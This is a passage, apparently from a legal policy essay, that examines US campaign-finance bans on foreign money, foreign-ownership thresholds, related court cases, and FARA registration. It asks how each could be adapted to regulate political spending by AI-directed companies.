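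- Paragraph (g) prohibits anyone from knowingly soliciting, accepting or receiving a foreign contribution.
- Paragraph (h) prohibits anyone from knowingly giving "substantial assistance" to a banned payment, for example by acting as a go-between.
- Paragraph (i) is the participation rule. A foreign national may not "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in" the decisions of a corporation, union, political committee or other person about its election-related activities.
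- Paragraph (j) extends the ban to presidential inaugurations.

The participation rule does not appear in the statute. The best statutory basis for it is the word "indirectly", since a foreigner who steers a company's donation is arguably making it indirectly. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a donor would now have a better chance of defeating the rule in court. If Congress wanted a similar rule for AI-directed entities, enacting it would be safer than leaving it to the FEC.

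Campaign treasurers enforce much of the ban. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017), an article for campaigns and donors, explains that a federal committee has ten days to return or deposit a doubtful contribution. If it deposits the money, it must confirm within 30 days that the contribution was legal, or refund it. A copy of the donor's valid US passport is usually enough proof. A treasurer would have no comparable way to check whether software had chosen to send a donation, unless the donor had "AIC" in its name.

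### How a foreign-owned company may spend

Because the ban ignores ownership, an American company that foreigners own may spend on politics if they stay out of the decisions and the money is the company's own. The FEC's current guidance page, also called *Foreign nationals*, sets conditions for an American subsidiary that wants a *separate segregated fund*, a political committee that a company runs with voluntary donations, mostly from its managers and shareholders:

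1. The subsidiary is a separate company with an American charter and its principal place of business in the United States.
2. The foreign parent does not finance the political spending, either directly or by subsidising the subsidiary, unless the subsidiary can show that its own domestic operations earned enough to cover it.
3. US citizens or permanent residents make all the decisions about running the fund.

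Similar conditions apply when a subsidiary spends its own money on state and local elections, where state law allows this. In 2006 the FEC approved a plan to donate by two subsidiaries of TransCanada, a Canadian company. The subsidiaries earned their own revenue and kept their own American bank accounts, and only citizens or permanent residents would choose the recipients. Nansay Hawaii's foreign parent regularly sent it money, so in 1992 the FEC let it donate if its accounts showed enough money from other sources, and warned that the parent's next payment could not replace what the subsidiary had given away. In 1989 the FEC had refused to approve a plan by Kuilima Development, whose political committee would have drawn most of its money from the company's foreign parent.

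The condition about decisions covers more than the choice of candidates. In one enforcement case, four foreign directors of an American subsidiary and one director who was not a foreign national voted to create a "contribution committee" and give it $50,000. They made the fifth director its only member, and the committee then gave money to state and local candidates. Although the foreign directors chose none of the candidates, the FEC treated the contributions as violations because those directors had helped decide to create and fund the committee. The company and the four directors paid a civil penalty. By contrast, when the subsidiary Extendicare asked for advice in 2000, the FEC approved its fund because a committee of citizens and permanent residents would oversee all of the fund's operations, even though only one of the company's three directors was a US citizen.

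Foreigners may still volunteer for campaigns. The FEC has let foreign volunteers design a political committee's graphics and website, speak at a candidate's events, and give a concert at a fundraiser, as long as they took no part in the campaign's decisions. This distinction between doing work and making decisions is useful for AI, because most firms that use AI in politics will use it for work such as drafting.

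### What already binds an AI-directed company

Some general campaign finance rules would apply to an AI-directed company even if no law mentioned AI. The most important is the ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates and parties. But a corporation may still buy its own advertisements and give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that spend independently of candidates.

According to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, the rules for an LLC depend on its federal tax treatment. An LLC that has chosen to be taxed as a corporation counts as one. Otherwise the FEC generally treats it as a partnership, and its contributions also count against its members' personal limits. But if its only member is a human, the FEC attributes its contributions to that member alone. An LLC whose members are all corporations may not contribute to candidates.

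It is unclear whether the rule for LLCs with one human member would cover an AIC. The regulation (*Contributions by persons other than multicandidate political committees* in the eCFR) defines an LLC as a business that its home state recognises as one. Delaware's draft bill gives the AIC its own chapter and never calls it an LLC, so on a literal reading the rule would not apply. The FEC could then treat the AIC as a corporation, which would bar it from giving to candidates but leave it free to fund super PACs.

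The FEC might instead follow its usual practice and look to the entity's federal tax classification. As its advisory opinion *AO 2009-02* explains, an LLC with a single member cannot be a partnership for federal tax purposes. It is either a corporation or "disregarded", meaning the tax authorities treat it as part of its owner. An AIC would probably have the same two options, because the Delaware General Assembly's draft classifies it as a partnership only for state taxes.

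If the FEC took this approach in case 3, where the AI agent of a citizen's AIC chooses which campaigns get money, every contribution the AIC made to a candidate would legally be the citizen's own. The current limit is $3,500 per candidate per election, so a citizen who personally gave that amount to a candidate the AI agent had already supported would break the law, perhaps without knowing it. During Delaware's trial period, the AIC's member would be another company. If that company were a corporation, the AIC could give nothing to candidates. If it were an LLC with one human owner, the FEC would have to decide whether to attribute the money through both companies to that owner.

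Attribution makes a human answerable for the money, but it also treats the owner as having chosen the candidate, which is false in case 3. Congress could correct this with a small change to an existing rule. An LLC that contributes must already tell the recipient how to attribute the money and affirm that it is eligible to give. Congress could extend that duty to AICs and also require them to state whether a human chose the recipient. According to the LobbyComply Blog, four commissioners declared in 2022 that the attribution rules also cover gifts to super PACs, so the new disclosure would apply to the largest contributions.

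The FEC has been lenient about such omissions, though. When complainants alleged that several LLCs were *straw donors*, which give someone else's money in their own name, commissioners preferred to treat the cases as failures to attribute the contributions.

### An AI version of the participation rule

Simply replacing "foreign national" with "AI system" in paragraph (i) would not work, for two reasons. First, software cannot obey a legal duty or pay a fine, so the duty has to fall on the company. Second, a ban on any participation is tolerable for foreigners only because they play no part in most American companies' political decisions, whereas AI will soon play some part in nearly every office decision, even if it only summarises a report for a director.

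The third condition for subsidiaries is a better model because it requires certain people to make the decision rather than listing everyone who must stay out of it. The following draft, which does not come from any bill, adapts that condition and the regulation's wording.

> An entity may not make a contribution, donation, expenditure or disbursement in connection with a federal, state or local election unless one or more human beings, each a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, have (1) set the amount available, (2) chosen the candidate, party or committee that will benefit, and (3) approved the payment, with enough information and authority to refuse it. An AI system may supply research, drafts and recommendations. The entity must keep a record of who made each decision and what they relied on.

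The table compares the present ban with the draft.

| Test case | Foreign-money ban today | Draft AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager approves advertisements that AI drafted | Does not apply | Allows the spending |
| 2. Board has never rejected an AI recommendation | Does not apply | Allows it if the directors could judge for themselves |
| 3. AIC with a citizen member; AI agent chooses | Does not apply | Prohibits it until a human chooses |
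| 4. The same AIC with a hidden foreign owner | Applies if the owner planned or financed the giving | Prohibits it until a citizen or permanent resident chooses |
| 5. Company with no human member | Does not apply | Prohibits it unless the company finds a human to choose |
| 6. AI agent with no company behind it | Does not apply | Binds nobody |

Case 2 shows what the draft loses by dropping the word "participate". A foreign consultant who recommended candidates to the board, as the AI system does, would be breaking the law however carefully the directors voted. Under the draft, an investigator would have to find out whether the directors understood what they were approving. Their perfect record of agreement proves little, since the AI system may have learned what the board likes. Boards would soon learn to keep minutes that showed some deliberation, and the rule might have little other effect.

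In case 3 the citizen has formed the AIC, paid in its capital and designated its AI agent. By the reasoning of the contribution-committee case, those steps alone count as participating in every later donation. The draft also requires the citizen to choose who benefits. It is hard to say whether a standing instruction to support, for example, every House candidate who favours lower corporate taxes would be enough. It probably should be, since a gift to a political action committee is no more precise. Alternatively, the draft would let the AIC pay out its profits to the citizen, who could donate them personally within the usual limits.

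The draft would be most useful in case 4. The present ban already covers a foreign owner who sets up an AIC to fund campaigns, because setting up and funding a donor counts as participation. It also limits the money, because an AIC's member has to supply its starting capital in cash, and here that cash ultimately comes from a foreigner. But suppose the owner forms the AIC to sell software, and two years later its AI agent, unprompted, gives $200,000 of the profits to a super PAC. No foreign national took part in that decision, so paragraph (i) does not clearly prohibit it, but no citizen took part either. A foreign owner who understood this could choose an AI agent with predictable political leanings and leave it alone. Requiring a human decision would close this gap, and the justification would be the familiar one of preventing foreign influence.

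A similar gap exists where the owner is American but the model's developer is foreign. A developer that deliberately trained a model to favour certain candidates would arguably be participating "indirectly" in the decisions of every company that relied on it. A developer that sold a general-purpose model with an unintended political bias would not be. The FEC would struggle to tell the two apart without evidence from inside the developer.

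In case 5, the company could satisfy the draft by paying someone to approve its donations. Luna, the AI agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, already hires employees. An approver whom the software can fire for saying no has little authority to refuse, and would resemble a straw donor, who lends their name to someone else's donation. A stricter version could require the approver to be an owner, which would exclude companies without owners.

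### Issue advocacy and ballot measures

The ban applies only to elections for office. In 1984 the FEC let a foreign national pay for broadcast advertisements about bias in the news media, because the ads mentioned no candidate, party or election. An AI rule modeled on the ban would exempt issue advocacy, and *Bluman* suggests that this exemption would be required.

Ballot measures, in which voters decide a question directly, also fall outside the ban unless the ballot campaign coordinates with a candidate. In 2012 foreign companies gave money to oppose a Los Angeles County measure requiring condoms in pornographic films, and the commissioners later split on whether that was illegal. In 2021 the FEC dismissed a complaint about foreign mining money in a Montana ballot campaign, reasoning that the federal act does not cover such campaigns.

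At least 19 states have passed bans of their own, nine of them in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Laws governing foreign spending in ballot measure campaigns*. Some are better models for an AI rule than the federal statute. California's statute, first enacted in 1997, includes a *control test*, a test of who actually decides for an entity. It covers a foreign corporation's American subsidiary if a foreign manager at the parent decides on the contribution. Montana generally treats an American company with majority foreign ownership as foreign, but exempts contributions that citizens or permanent residents make entirely from the company's American earnings. Kansas requires campaigns to certify that none of their donors has knowingly taken more than $100,000 from foreign nationals in the previous four years, which makes it harder to pass money through an intermediary.

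In 2023, Maine's voters approved a broader ban that includes companies in which a foreign government owns as little as 5%. A federal court permanently blocked important parts of it in the autumn of 2026, as Erikson (2026) reported in *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision*.

The dispute in Ohio concerns a ban on spending by individuals. Governor Mike DeWine signed the law in June 2024, and it covers both candidates and statewide ballot issues. Unlike the federal ban, it applies to lawful permanent residents. The fine for a violation is $10,000 or three times the sum involved, whichever is greater, and the attorney general must investigate any violation that a voter alleges. The plaintiffs included Elisa Bredendiek, a German citizen and permanent resident who teaches languages at a Cleveland high school. She feared that even paying for petrol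 and parking to attend a rally might count as illegal spending.

The litigation has gone back and forth:

- Just before the law took effect, a federal district court held that the ban on permanent residents was probably unconstitutional. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *OPAWL*, pointed out that permanent residents may fight and die in the American armed forces. Because the court blocked the law's whole definition of a foreign individual, its order also protected foreigners who were not permanent residents, as the Sixth Circuit later noted.
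- In October 2024 a panel of that appeals court voted two to one to let Ohio enforce the law for the time being. The majority opinion, by Judge Thapar, in *OPAWL*, extended the self-government argument from *Bluman* to permanent residents and to ballot measures, which Thapar called "the quintessential form of direct democracy". Judge Stephanie Davis dissented, because Ohio had no evidence that permanent residents were the source of the problem.
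- In September 2025 another panel threw out the district court's order, so Ohio may enforce the law while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Ban on Foreign Nationals' Campaign Donations Can Proceed* (2025).

In June 2025, a federal judge in Kansas agreed with Thapar's view of ballot measures and refused to block the state's law. If this view prevails, states will have more freedom to exclude outsiders from ballot campaigns than Congress has used in candidate elections. That would not necessarily let them treat an AI-directed company as an outsider. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that corporations may spend on ballot measures, and Ohio's law does not treat a company as foreign if it has an American charter and an American headquarters, whoever owns it. The AIC in case 4 could therefore spend its own earnings on an Ohio ballot measure, as long as its foreign owner was not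 spending through it.

### How well the ban has worked

The two largest recent penalties concerned American companies with foreign owners. In one case, American Pacific International Capital, a California company owned by a Chinese couple, gave $1.3 million in 2015 to Right to Rise, a super PAC that supported Jeb Bush for president. Bush's brother Neil, who sat on the company's board, suggested the donation, and the owners approved it. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint in 2016 after *The Intercept* reported the story. In March 2019, three years after Bush left the race, the FEC announced penalties of $550,000 for the company and $390,000 for the super PAC.

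The other company was Zekelman Industries, a Chicago steel-tube maker run by the Canadian billionaire Barry Zekelman. In 2018 one of its American subsidiaries gave $1.75 million to America First Action, a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. The FEC found that Barry Zekelman had taken part in the decision, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $975,000. This case also followed press reports and a complaint from the Campaign Legal Center.

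The participation rule worked in both cases, allowing the FEC to penalize American companies for donations that would otherwise have been lawful. But the penalties came about four years after the donations. American Pacific's penalty was 42% of its donation, and Zekelman Industries' was 56%. Arbel expects AI-run companies to respond to liability as a rational firm would, and a rational firm might well accept a modest chance of a penalty about half the size of its donation, years after the election.

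Both investigations also relied on emails and interviews from people who knew what had happened. A company run by software may have no such people. An AIC's signed records would help fill the gap, but only once somebody had a reason to ask for them.

Prosecutors can do more than the FEC if they can prove that someone broke the law knowingly and wilfully. Lev Parnas and Igor Fruman, two Florida businessmen, took $1 million from Andrey Muraviev, a Russian investor, to pay for donations to American politicians who might help a planned cannabis business. They also donated $325,000 to America First Action in the name of Global Energy Producers, a company they had recently formed, although the money was not the company's. Prosecutors charged them in October 2019. Fruman pleaded guilty to soliciting a foreign contribution, and in January 2022 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.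 A jury convicted Parnas in October 2021, and in June 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 months, partly for an unrelated fraud.

That prosecution depended on showing what two men knew and intended. If an AI agent had moved the money by itself, the government would have needed either a human who knew about it or a way to treat information held by the software as the company's knowledge. In the second case, it could have fined the company but imprisoned nobody.

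The FEC is also prone to deadlock. It needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats. In 2019, when only four commissioners were in office, they split two to two over whether to investigate claims that Russian money had reached the National Rifle Association, and the case ended.

The FEC has lacked the four members it needs for a quorum since 30 April 2025. It has had only two members, both Democrats, since October 2025, according to the LobbyComply Blog's *A FEC Quorum May Be Restored with New Presidential Nominations* (2026). Garrett (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explained that without a quorum the FEC cannot hold hearings, write rules or enforce the law, although the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The 2026 midterm elections therefore took place without a working civil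 regulator.

President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. A Senate committee approved them on 1 December, and the full Senate appears likely to confirm them before Democrats take control in January, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third of them are close to the five-year time limit. The American Pacific case took four years while the FEC was working, so a pause as long as the present one would have pushed it past the limit.

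If the Senate confirms both nominees, the FEC will have two Republicans and two Democrats, and it will need all four votes to act. Until then, the FEC cannot give a founder a binding answer on whether an AIC's donations would count as the member's own.

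## Companies that are partly foreign, and how much influence is enough

The federal ban allows a Delaware company with one Canadian owner to spend on elections, as long as citizens or permanent residents make the decisions and the company earned the money in the United States. Some legislatures consider this too generous and have passed laws that also restrict companies based on their ownership. Few large companies are entirely American or entirely foreign, so these laws need an *ownership threshold*, the share of foreign ownership at which a company may no longer spend. A domestic company that reaches it is called a *foreign-influenced corporation*. Anyone who wanted to restrict AI-directed companies would have to draw a similar line, since most firms that use AI let it make some decisions and leave others to people.

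### The 1% and 5% rules

Seattle set the pattern in January 2020 by barring a company from spending money on city elections if a single foreign investor owns 1% or more of it, or if foreign investors together own 5% or more. San Jose adopted the same thresholds in 2024. According to a survey by the law firm Steptoe, nobody has gone to court to challenge either ordinance or a 2018 Alaska law with a 5% threshold.

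Minnesota used Seattle's thresholds in a 2023 law on state and local elections and ballot questions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota blocked the law in *Minnesota Chamber of Commerce v. Choi* (2025), which describes the law's terms. A company also counted as foreign-influenced if a foreign investor took any part, "directly or indirectly", in its political decisions. The chief executive had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company was not foreign-influenced on the day it made a political payment. A knowing violation carried up to five years in prison.

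The law that Maine's voters approved in 2023 restricts only influence from foreign governments and from companies majority-owned by a foreign government. An organisation may not spend on candidates or referendums if one of these owns at least 5% of it or takes part in its decisions about election spending.

Congress has a bill along Seattle's lines. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and 12 colleagues introduced the *Get Foreign Money Out of U.S. Elections Act* (2026), or S. 5075, on 22 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Rules Committee. It would extend the federal ban to a for-profit business if:

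- one foreign national owns 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly;
- one foreign national owns 1% or more of it;
- two or more foreign nationals together own 5% or more of it; or
- foreign nationals have the power to direct its decisions, either about its American interests in general or about elections.

Only foreign nationals located outside the United States count. The 50% test looks redundant, because any company that meets it also meets the 1% test. Its purpose is probably to make a majority-foreign company count as a foreign owner of the companies it invests in. The last test covers power that foreigners hold, even if they don't use it, while the current federal rule applies only when they take part in a decision.

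The Senate bill does not mention AI, but it would settle most of case 4, the AIC whose hidden owner is foreign. If that owner lived abroad, the AIC could not spend money on politics, even if its AI agent chose a donation without the owner's knowledge. The ownership tests would not apply if the owner lived in Seattle on a work visa, or if the AIC were a non-profit.

Every AIC that spent money on politics would have trouble meeting the bill's certification requirement. Within seven days of a payment, the chief executive or "highest ranking official" would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the business was not a foreign national. An AIC's manager is software, which cannot commit perjury, so Congress would have to require the member to sign.

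### Why a 1% owner might matter

Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group that helped develop the model for these laws, argued for them in testimony to the Hawaii Senate. The group starts from the Supreme Court's description of corporations as associations of citizens. It argues that a company with foreign shareholders is at best a mixture of citizens and foreigners, and that the money it spends on politics partly belongs to foreigners.

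A disciplined investor with 1% of the votes can have a lot of influence over a listed company, because most shareholders rarely vote and do not coordinate. In a large multinational, such an investor would usually be among the ten biggest shareholders. It can propose resolutions, campaign to replace directors, threaten to sell its shares all at once, or call the chief executive. Often it does not need to do anything, because executives know who the big shareholders are and avoid displeasing them.

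Seattle took its 1% threshold from a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on which shareholders could put a proposal to a vote. The commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, dropped that threshold in 2020, partly because even large, active investors seldom owned 1% of a company. Sarah Haan, a law professor who was Minnesota's expert witness, pointed out that a shareholder can now submit a proposal after holding $2,000 of stock for three years.

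This is a good argument that a 1% owner can get management's attention, but it depends on the other 99% being scattered among shareholders who don't vote their shares. If one citizen owns the other 99%, a foreigner with 1% has almost no influence, yet the Seattle rule treats the two companies alike.

The combined 5% threshold is harder to defend. Federal securities law requires an investor, or a group of investors acting together, to disclose a 5% stake, but Seattle's rule adds up the holdings of foreign investors who may have no connection to each other. Free Speech For People says that foreign investors tend to share interests in areas such as tax and trade. They may still want different things from Seattle's city council, or nothing at all. The group also concedes that neither corporate law nor research gives a clear point at which foreign investors' combined holdings begin to affect a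 company's decisions.

The thresholds would cover most large listed companies. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supports them, studied 111 companies in the S&P 500 index in 2019. It found that 74% had a single foreign owner above the 1% threshold, and 98% exceeded the 5% threshold for combined foreign ownership. Among much smaller listed companies, 28% exceeded the 5% threshold. Supporters would say this reflects who owns American business. By their figures, foreigners held about 5% of US corporate equity in 1982 and 40% by 2019. But a rule that covers 98% of the large companies in the sample is close to a general ban on their political spending, which the Supreme Court ruled out in *Citizens United*.

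### A company that citizens almost entirely own

Suppose American citizens own 94% of a Seattle coffee roaster, and twelve investors in twelve other countries own 0.5% each. None of them reaches the 1% threshold for a single foreign investor, but their combined 6% exceeds the 5% threshold for all foreign investors, so the roaster may not spend money opposing a city council candidate.

The twelve foreign investors have never met, and if they all voted together they would lose by 940 to 60. If two of them sold their shares to citizens, foreigners would still own exactly 5% and the roaster still couldn't buy political advertisements. If a third sold, the foreign share would fall to 4.5% and the roaster could buy them, although the same people would be running it in the same way.

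Federal law would let the roaster spend throughout, provided that the twelve foreign shareholders stayed out of the decision. Supporters answer that the owners of the other 94% lose nothing, because they can spend their own money or form another company without foreign shareholders. That is true of the owners as individuals, but the cup tax would fall on the roaster, which cannot argue against it.

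### What the courts made of the thresholds

Judge Eric Tostrud suspended Minnesota's law in December 2023, before it took effect, and blocked it permanently on 7 February 2025. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in stopping foreign shareholders from controlling or influencing a company's election spending. The problem was that Minnesota could not name one company that a foreign minority investor had influenced to make a political payment in the state. Haan testified that she would not expect to have evidence of such influence, because it would be secret.

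The state cited American Pacific, the California company that the FEC penalised for its gift to the super PAC supporting Jeb Bush, but foreigners with a majority stake were behind that donation. Tostrud compared this to citing a driver who did 100 miles an hour in California to justify a 25-mile-an-hour limit across Minnesota.

The Minnesota district court also found that the law covered too much and too little. It restricted companies whose foreign investors were entirely passive, but left out labour unions and partnerships. Because it counted only foreign individuals "outside of the United States", a company half owned by a foreign individual could spend while that owner was in the United States but not while the owner was abroad. Judge Tostrud concluded that the federal participation rule was a narrower way to serve the same interest. The court later awarded the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce,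 which had sued, $706,856 in attorneys' fees, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Minnesota Commerce Group Gets Fees in Political Contribution Row*.

Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit unanimously kept Maine's law on hold in *Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission on Governmental Ethics and Election*, decided on 11 July 2025. The lead plaintiff is an electricity company that has operated in Maine for more than 125 years. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owned 8.7% of a Spanish company that owned 81.6% of the utility's American parent, and the fund also held 3.7% of that parent directly. Qatar's indirect stake in the utility was therefore between 7% and 11%, enough under the law to bar the utility from spending on Maine's elections.

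The utility and its affiliates had contributed nearly $73 million to Maine campaigns over a decade. But voters were deciding whether to stop a transmission line that had already cost $450 million, and whether to seize the company's assets. The judges thought the utility was protecting itself, and saw no evidence that Qatar had tried to influence it.

Maine's best evidence concerned a different company, which had given about $22 million and belonged entirely to the province of Québec. The judges replied that an example of 100% ownership does not show why the line should be at 5%, when it could be at 50% or 100%. They also rejected the comparison with securities law, because under that law an investor who reaches 5% only has to disclose the stake. Since the ownership of a listed company can change within a day, a cautious company would probably say nothing rather than risk prosecution.

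The First Circuit even suspected the motives behind the law, writing that the 5% threshold was starting to look like "an end-run around *Citizens United*" or an attempt to silence the utilities in a debate about themselves. Free Speech For People (2025) objected that nothing in the evidence supported such suspicions about Maine's voters. A group of corporate law experts had also told the court that the 5% figure was not arbitrary (Haan, *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate and Securities Law Experts*).

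Supporters of the 5% threshold are right that influence can be hard to prove. If executives anticipate what a large shareholder wants, there will be no email for an investigator to find, and a court that insists on examples of influence may never see any. But the same difficulty applies to every threshold, so it doesn't show that 5% is the right one.

The case then went back to the district court. Versant Power (2025), Maine's other large utility, argued that a state has no legitimate interest in stopping foreign governments from influencing an American company before it speaks. The Campaign Legal Center's *Amicus Brief in Central Maine Power Company v. Maine Commission on Governmental* (2026) asked the court to uphold at least the ban on spending by foreign governments themselves and the related disclosure rules. In autumn 2026, the court issued a permanent ruling against important parts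 of the law without a trial, based on the written pleadings, Erikson reported.

### What a 5% stake would mean for AI

None of these laws mentions AI, so a legislature would have to set an AI threshold by analogy. It could measure the share of decisions that an AI system makes, the share it makes without human review, or the share of a company's owners that are AI-directed. The table applies each measure to the first three test cases, assuming that humans own the companies in cases 1 and 2.

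| Measure | Case 1: manager approves ads that AI drafted | Case 2: board has never rejected an AI recommendation | Case 3: AI agent of a citizen's AIC chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions AI makes | 0% of the payments, most of the wording | 0% or 100%, depending on what counts as the decision | 100% |
| Share AI makes without review | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Share of owners that are AI-directed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

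**Share of decisions.** Choosing which decisions to count is hard. If a delivery company's software makes two million routing decisions a day and its human managers approve all ten of its political donations each year, AI makes well over 99.99% of the company's decisions but none of the political ones. The count should therefore include only political decisions, but these vary greatly in size. If humans approve 49 gifts of $100 and the software makes one gift of $1 million, the software has made 2% of the decisions but spent 99.5% of the money.

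Counting dollars would fix that example but would not help with case 2. There, the AI system's share is zero if the board's vote is the decision, and 100% if the system's recommendation really settles the matter. Somebody would have to work out who decided before calculating the share, and knowing that would make the percentage unnecessary.

**Share without review.** This measure does better because it separates case 1 from case 3 in the way most people would expect. But it gives the board in case 2 the same score as the careful manager in case 1, since the directors vote every time. A regulator might try to detect rubber-stamping by checking how often the board rejects a recommendation, but this would need a lot of data. A board that considered each recommendation independently and rejected one in 20 on average would still have a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row. That chance would fall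 below 5% only after about 60 straight approvals, and many companies will never make 60 political payments. A board that knew about the test could also reject a small donation now and then.

Reviewers can judge only the options they are shown. Suppose the AI system in case 2 considers 40 candidates and shows the directors the three it ranks highest. The directors may study those three carefully, but the software has already eliminated the other 37 by itself. The share that goes without review is 0% if the law counts only recommendations and 92.5% if it counts every candidate considered.

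The **share of AI-directed owners** is the closest copy of Seattle's rule and the worst of the three measures. The AIC in case 3 scores zero because a citizen owns all of it, even though software makes all its political choices. By the supporters' own test, it is a purer association of citizens than almost any company in the S&P 500. But a brewery run by humans could lose its right to spend on politics if an AI-directed investment fund bought 1% of its shares.

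The measure also requires a separate test to identify which owners are AI-directed. It may give no answer in the version of case 5 where two companies own each other. If a company counts as AI-directed whenever its owner does, the rule is equally consistent with both companies being AI-directed and with neither being AI-directed.

### Why a percentage measures AI influence badly

The percentage of stock held by foreigners is a crude measure of their influence, but the law attaches votes and a claim on profits to each share. The percentage of decisions made by AI would be a worse measure, because decisions vary so much in importance. Choosing which super PAC gets the year's budget may matter more than a thousand choices about the wording of advertisements. The percentage could also change whenever the company updated its software or an employee went on leave. The First Circuit worried that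 companies would stay silent because they could not be sure of their foreign ownership on a given day. Companies would find it much harder to be sure what percentage of their decisions AI was making.

A legislature would also have to defend the threshold it chose. Maine could not explain why it set its foreign-ownership threshold at 5% rather than 50%, even though shares are easy to count. A state that barred companies from political spending once AI made 20% of their political decisions would have to justify the 20% with no research to cite and no agreed way to measure AI's share.

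Judge Aframe, one of the three First Circuit judges in the Maine case, agreed with the result but suggested a different approach in a separate opinion. Aframe would let a state ban foreigners from participating in elections, but not ban an American company from speaking because foreigners may have influenced it. Every speaker gets ideas from somewhere, and unless a foreign government controls the company, the company itself decides what to say. This distinction can be applied to the first three AI cases without a numerical threshold. In cases 1 and 2 the software influences people who then decide, while in case 3 it makes the decision. The drawback is that the board in case 2 would not be restricted at all, even if no director reads the recommendations.

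S. 5075 is at the other extreme. It would require political committees run by corporations to certify that they do not "solicit or accept recommendations" from any foreign national about their contributions. If "AI system" replaced "foreign national", the rule would prohibit what the board does in case 2. It would also prohibit a committee treasurer from asking a chatbot which House candidates to support.

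A certificate about each payment would be more workable. Tostrud noted that Minnesota had not explained why it could not use one like Washington State's, in which contributors certify that no foreign national took part in the decision. An AI version could require companies to certify that a human chose the recipient. The board in case 2 could still certify this too easily, but the company would have to certify each payment separately and would not need to calculate a percentage.

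The combined 5% rule rests on the idea that separate owners can pursue the same goals without coordinating, which may suit AI better than it suits foreigners. Twelve unrelated investors in a coffee roaster probably won't do so, but ten thousand AICs that run on the same model might. A percentage calculated within a single AIC wouldn't show this, so a regulator would have to look at the recipient, such as a super PAC, and calculate how much of its money came from companies using one developer's model. A threshold for that share could usefully trigger disclosure, which is all that the 5% rule in securities law does.

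## Registration of those who act for foreign principals

Under FARA, an American may lobby Congress for the Saudi government as long as the American registers and reports the work. A similar law for AI-directed entities would not stop a citizen from spending money through an AIC, so it would avoid the main objection to a ban. It also would not need an ownership threshold. But it would depend on people filing honest reports on time, and FARA's history in that respect is not encouraging.

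### How FARA works

The statute, available in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, consists mostly of definitions that build on one another. Suppose a foreign trade ministry asks a public relations firm in Ohio to help persuade Congress to lift a tariff.

The ministry is a foreign principal, as are foreign political parties and nearly anyone outside the United States. As in the ban on campaign money, a company's status depends on where it is chartered and headquartered, not on who owns it. An individual's status depends more on location than on citizenship, so a Canadian who lives in Chicago is not a foreign principal, but an American who has settled permanently in Portugal is.

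The Ohio firm becomes the ministry's agent if it acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the ministry. The firm can also become the ministry's agent through an intermediary, such as a trade association that makes the request and gets most of its financing from the ministry. The firm can be an agent without a contract or a fee, according to Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. The hardest term to apply is "request," which a federal appeals court in New York placed somewhere between a command and a plea in 1982, leaving its scope unclear. The Justice Department has said it looks for evidence that the principal gave the agent a task.

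Agency alone does not trigger registration. The firm must also do one of four kinds of work in the United States for the principal:

- political activities, which means anything the firm believes or intends will influence American officials, or any part of the public, about US policy or a foreign government's interests;
- public relations, publicity or political consulting;
- collecting or handing out money;
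- representing the principal before federal officials.

There is no minimum amount, so a single meeting with an official can be enough.

The exemptions then remove most of the people these definitions cover. They exempt diplomats, lawyers in court proceedings, and people engaged only in private, non-political trade or in religious, academic or artistic work. Lobbyists for foreign companies may instead register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires much less disclosure, but lobbyists for foreign governments and political parties may not. The department's regulations also exempt political work that directly furthers a foreign company's real business, unless a foreign government directs the work or the work directly promotes that government's interests. Covington counted only about 550 registrants in March 2026 and attributed the low number to the exemptions and widespread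 non-compliance.

If no exemption applies, the Ohio firm has ten days to file a sworn statement. The firm must name its owners, directors and employees, describe its work for the ministry, attach the contract and report the money received and spent. It must also list its own recent campaign contributions, so a FARA file can show political donations as well as lobbying. The firm must update the statement every six months and keep its records for three years after the work ends. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison.

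The firm must also label the leaflets, films and posts it distributes for the ministry with a conspicuous statement that it is distributing them on the ministry's behalf, and it must send the department copies within 48 hours.

The Supreme Court considered this part of the law in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Justice Department had classified them as "political propaganda", the statute's term at the time for materials that needed a label, and Keene feared that voters would hold the phrase against him. The Court ruled against him, five to three. The majority considered Congress's definition of the term neutral and noted that Keene could show the films and explain the classification to the audience. The dissenters replied that the public does not read statutory definitions.

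Keene objected to the term "political propaganda" more than to the duty to disclose, so *Meese v. Keene* supports compulsory labels less than it might seem. Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995, although the old term survives in two other passages of the Act. A label for AI would be safest if it stated a neutral fact, such as "An AI system directs the company that paid for this."

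### The AI-directed entity as principal

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) does not mention AI, but it could be rewritten to cover AI in two ways. An AI-directed entity could take the place of the foreign principal, so that people who work for it have to register. Or the AI could take the place of the agent, acting for somebody who stays hidden. Both versions come from substituting words in the statute, not from any bill.

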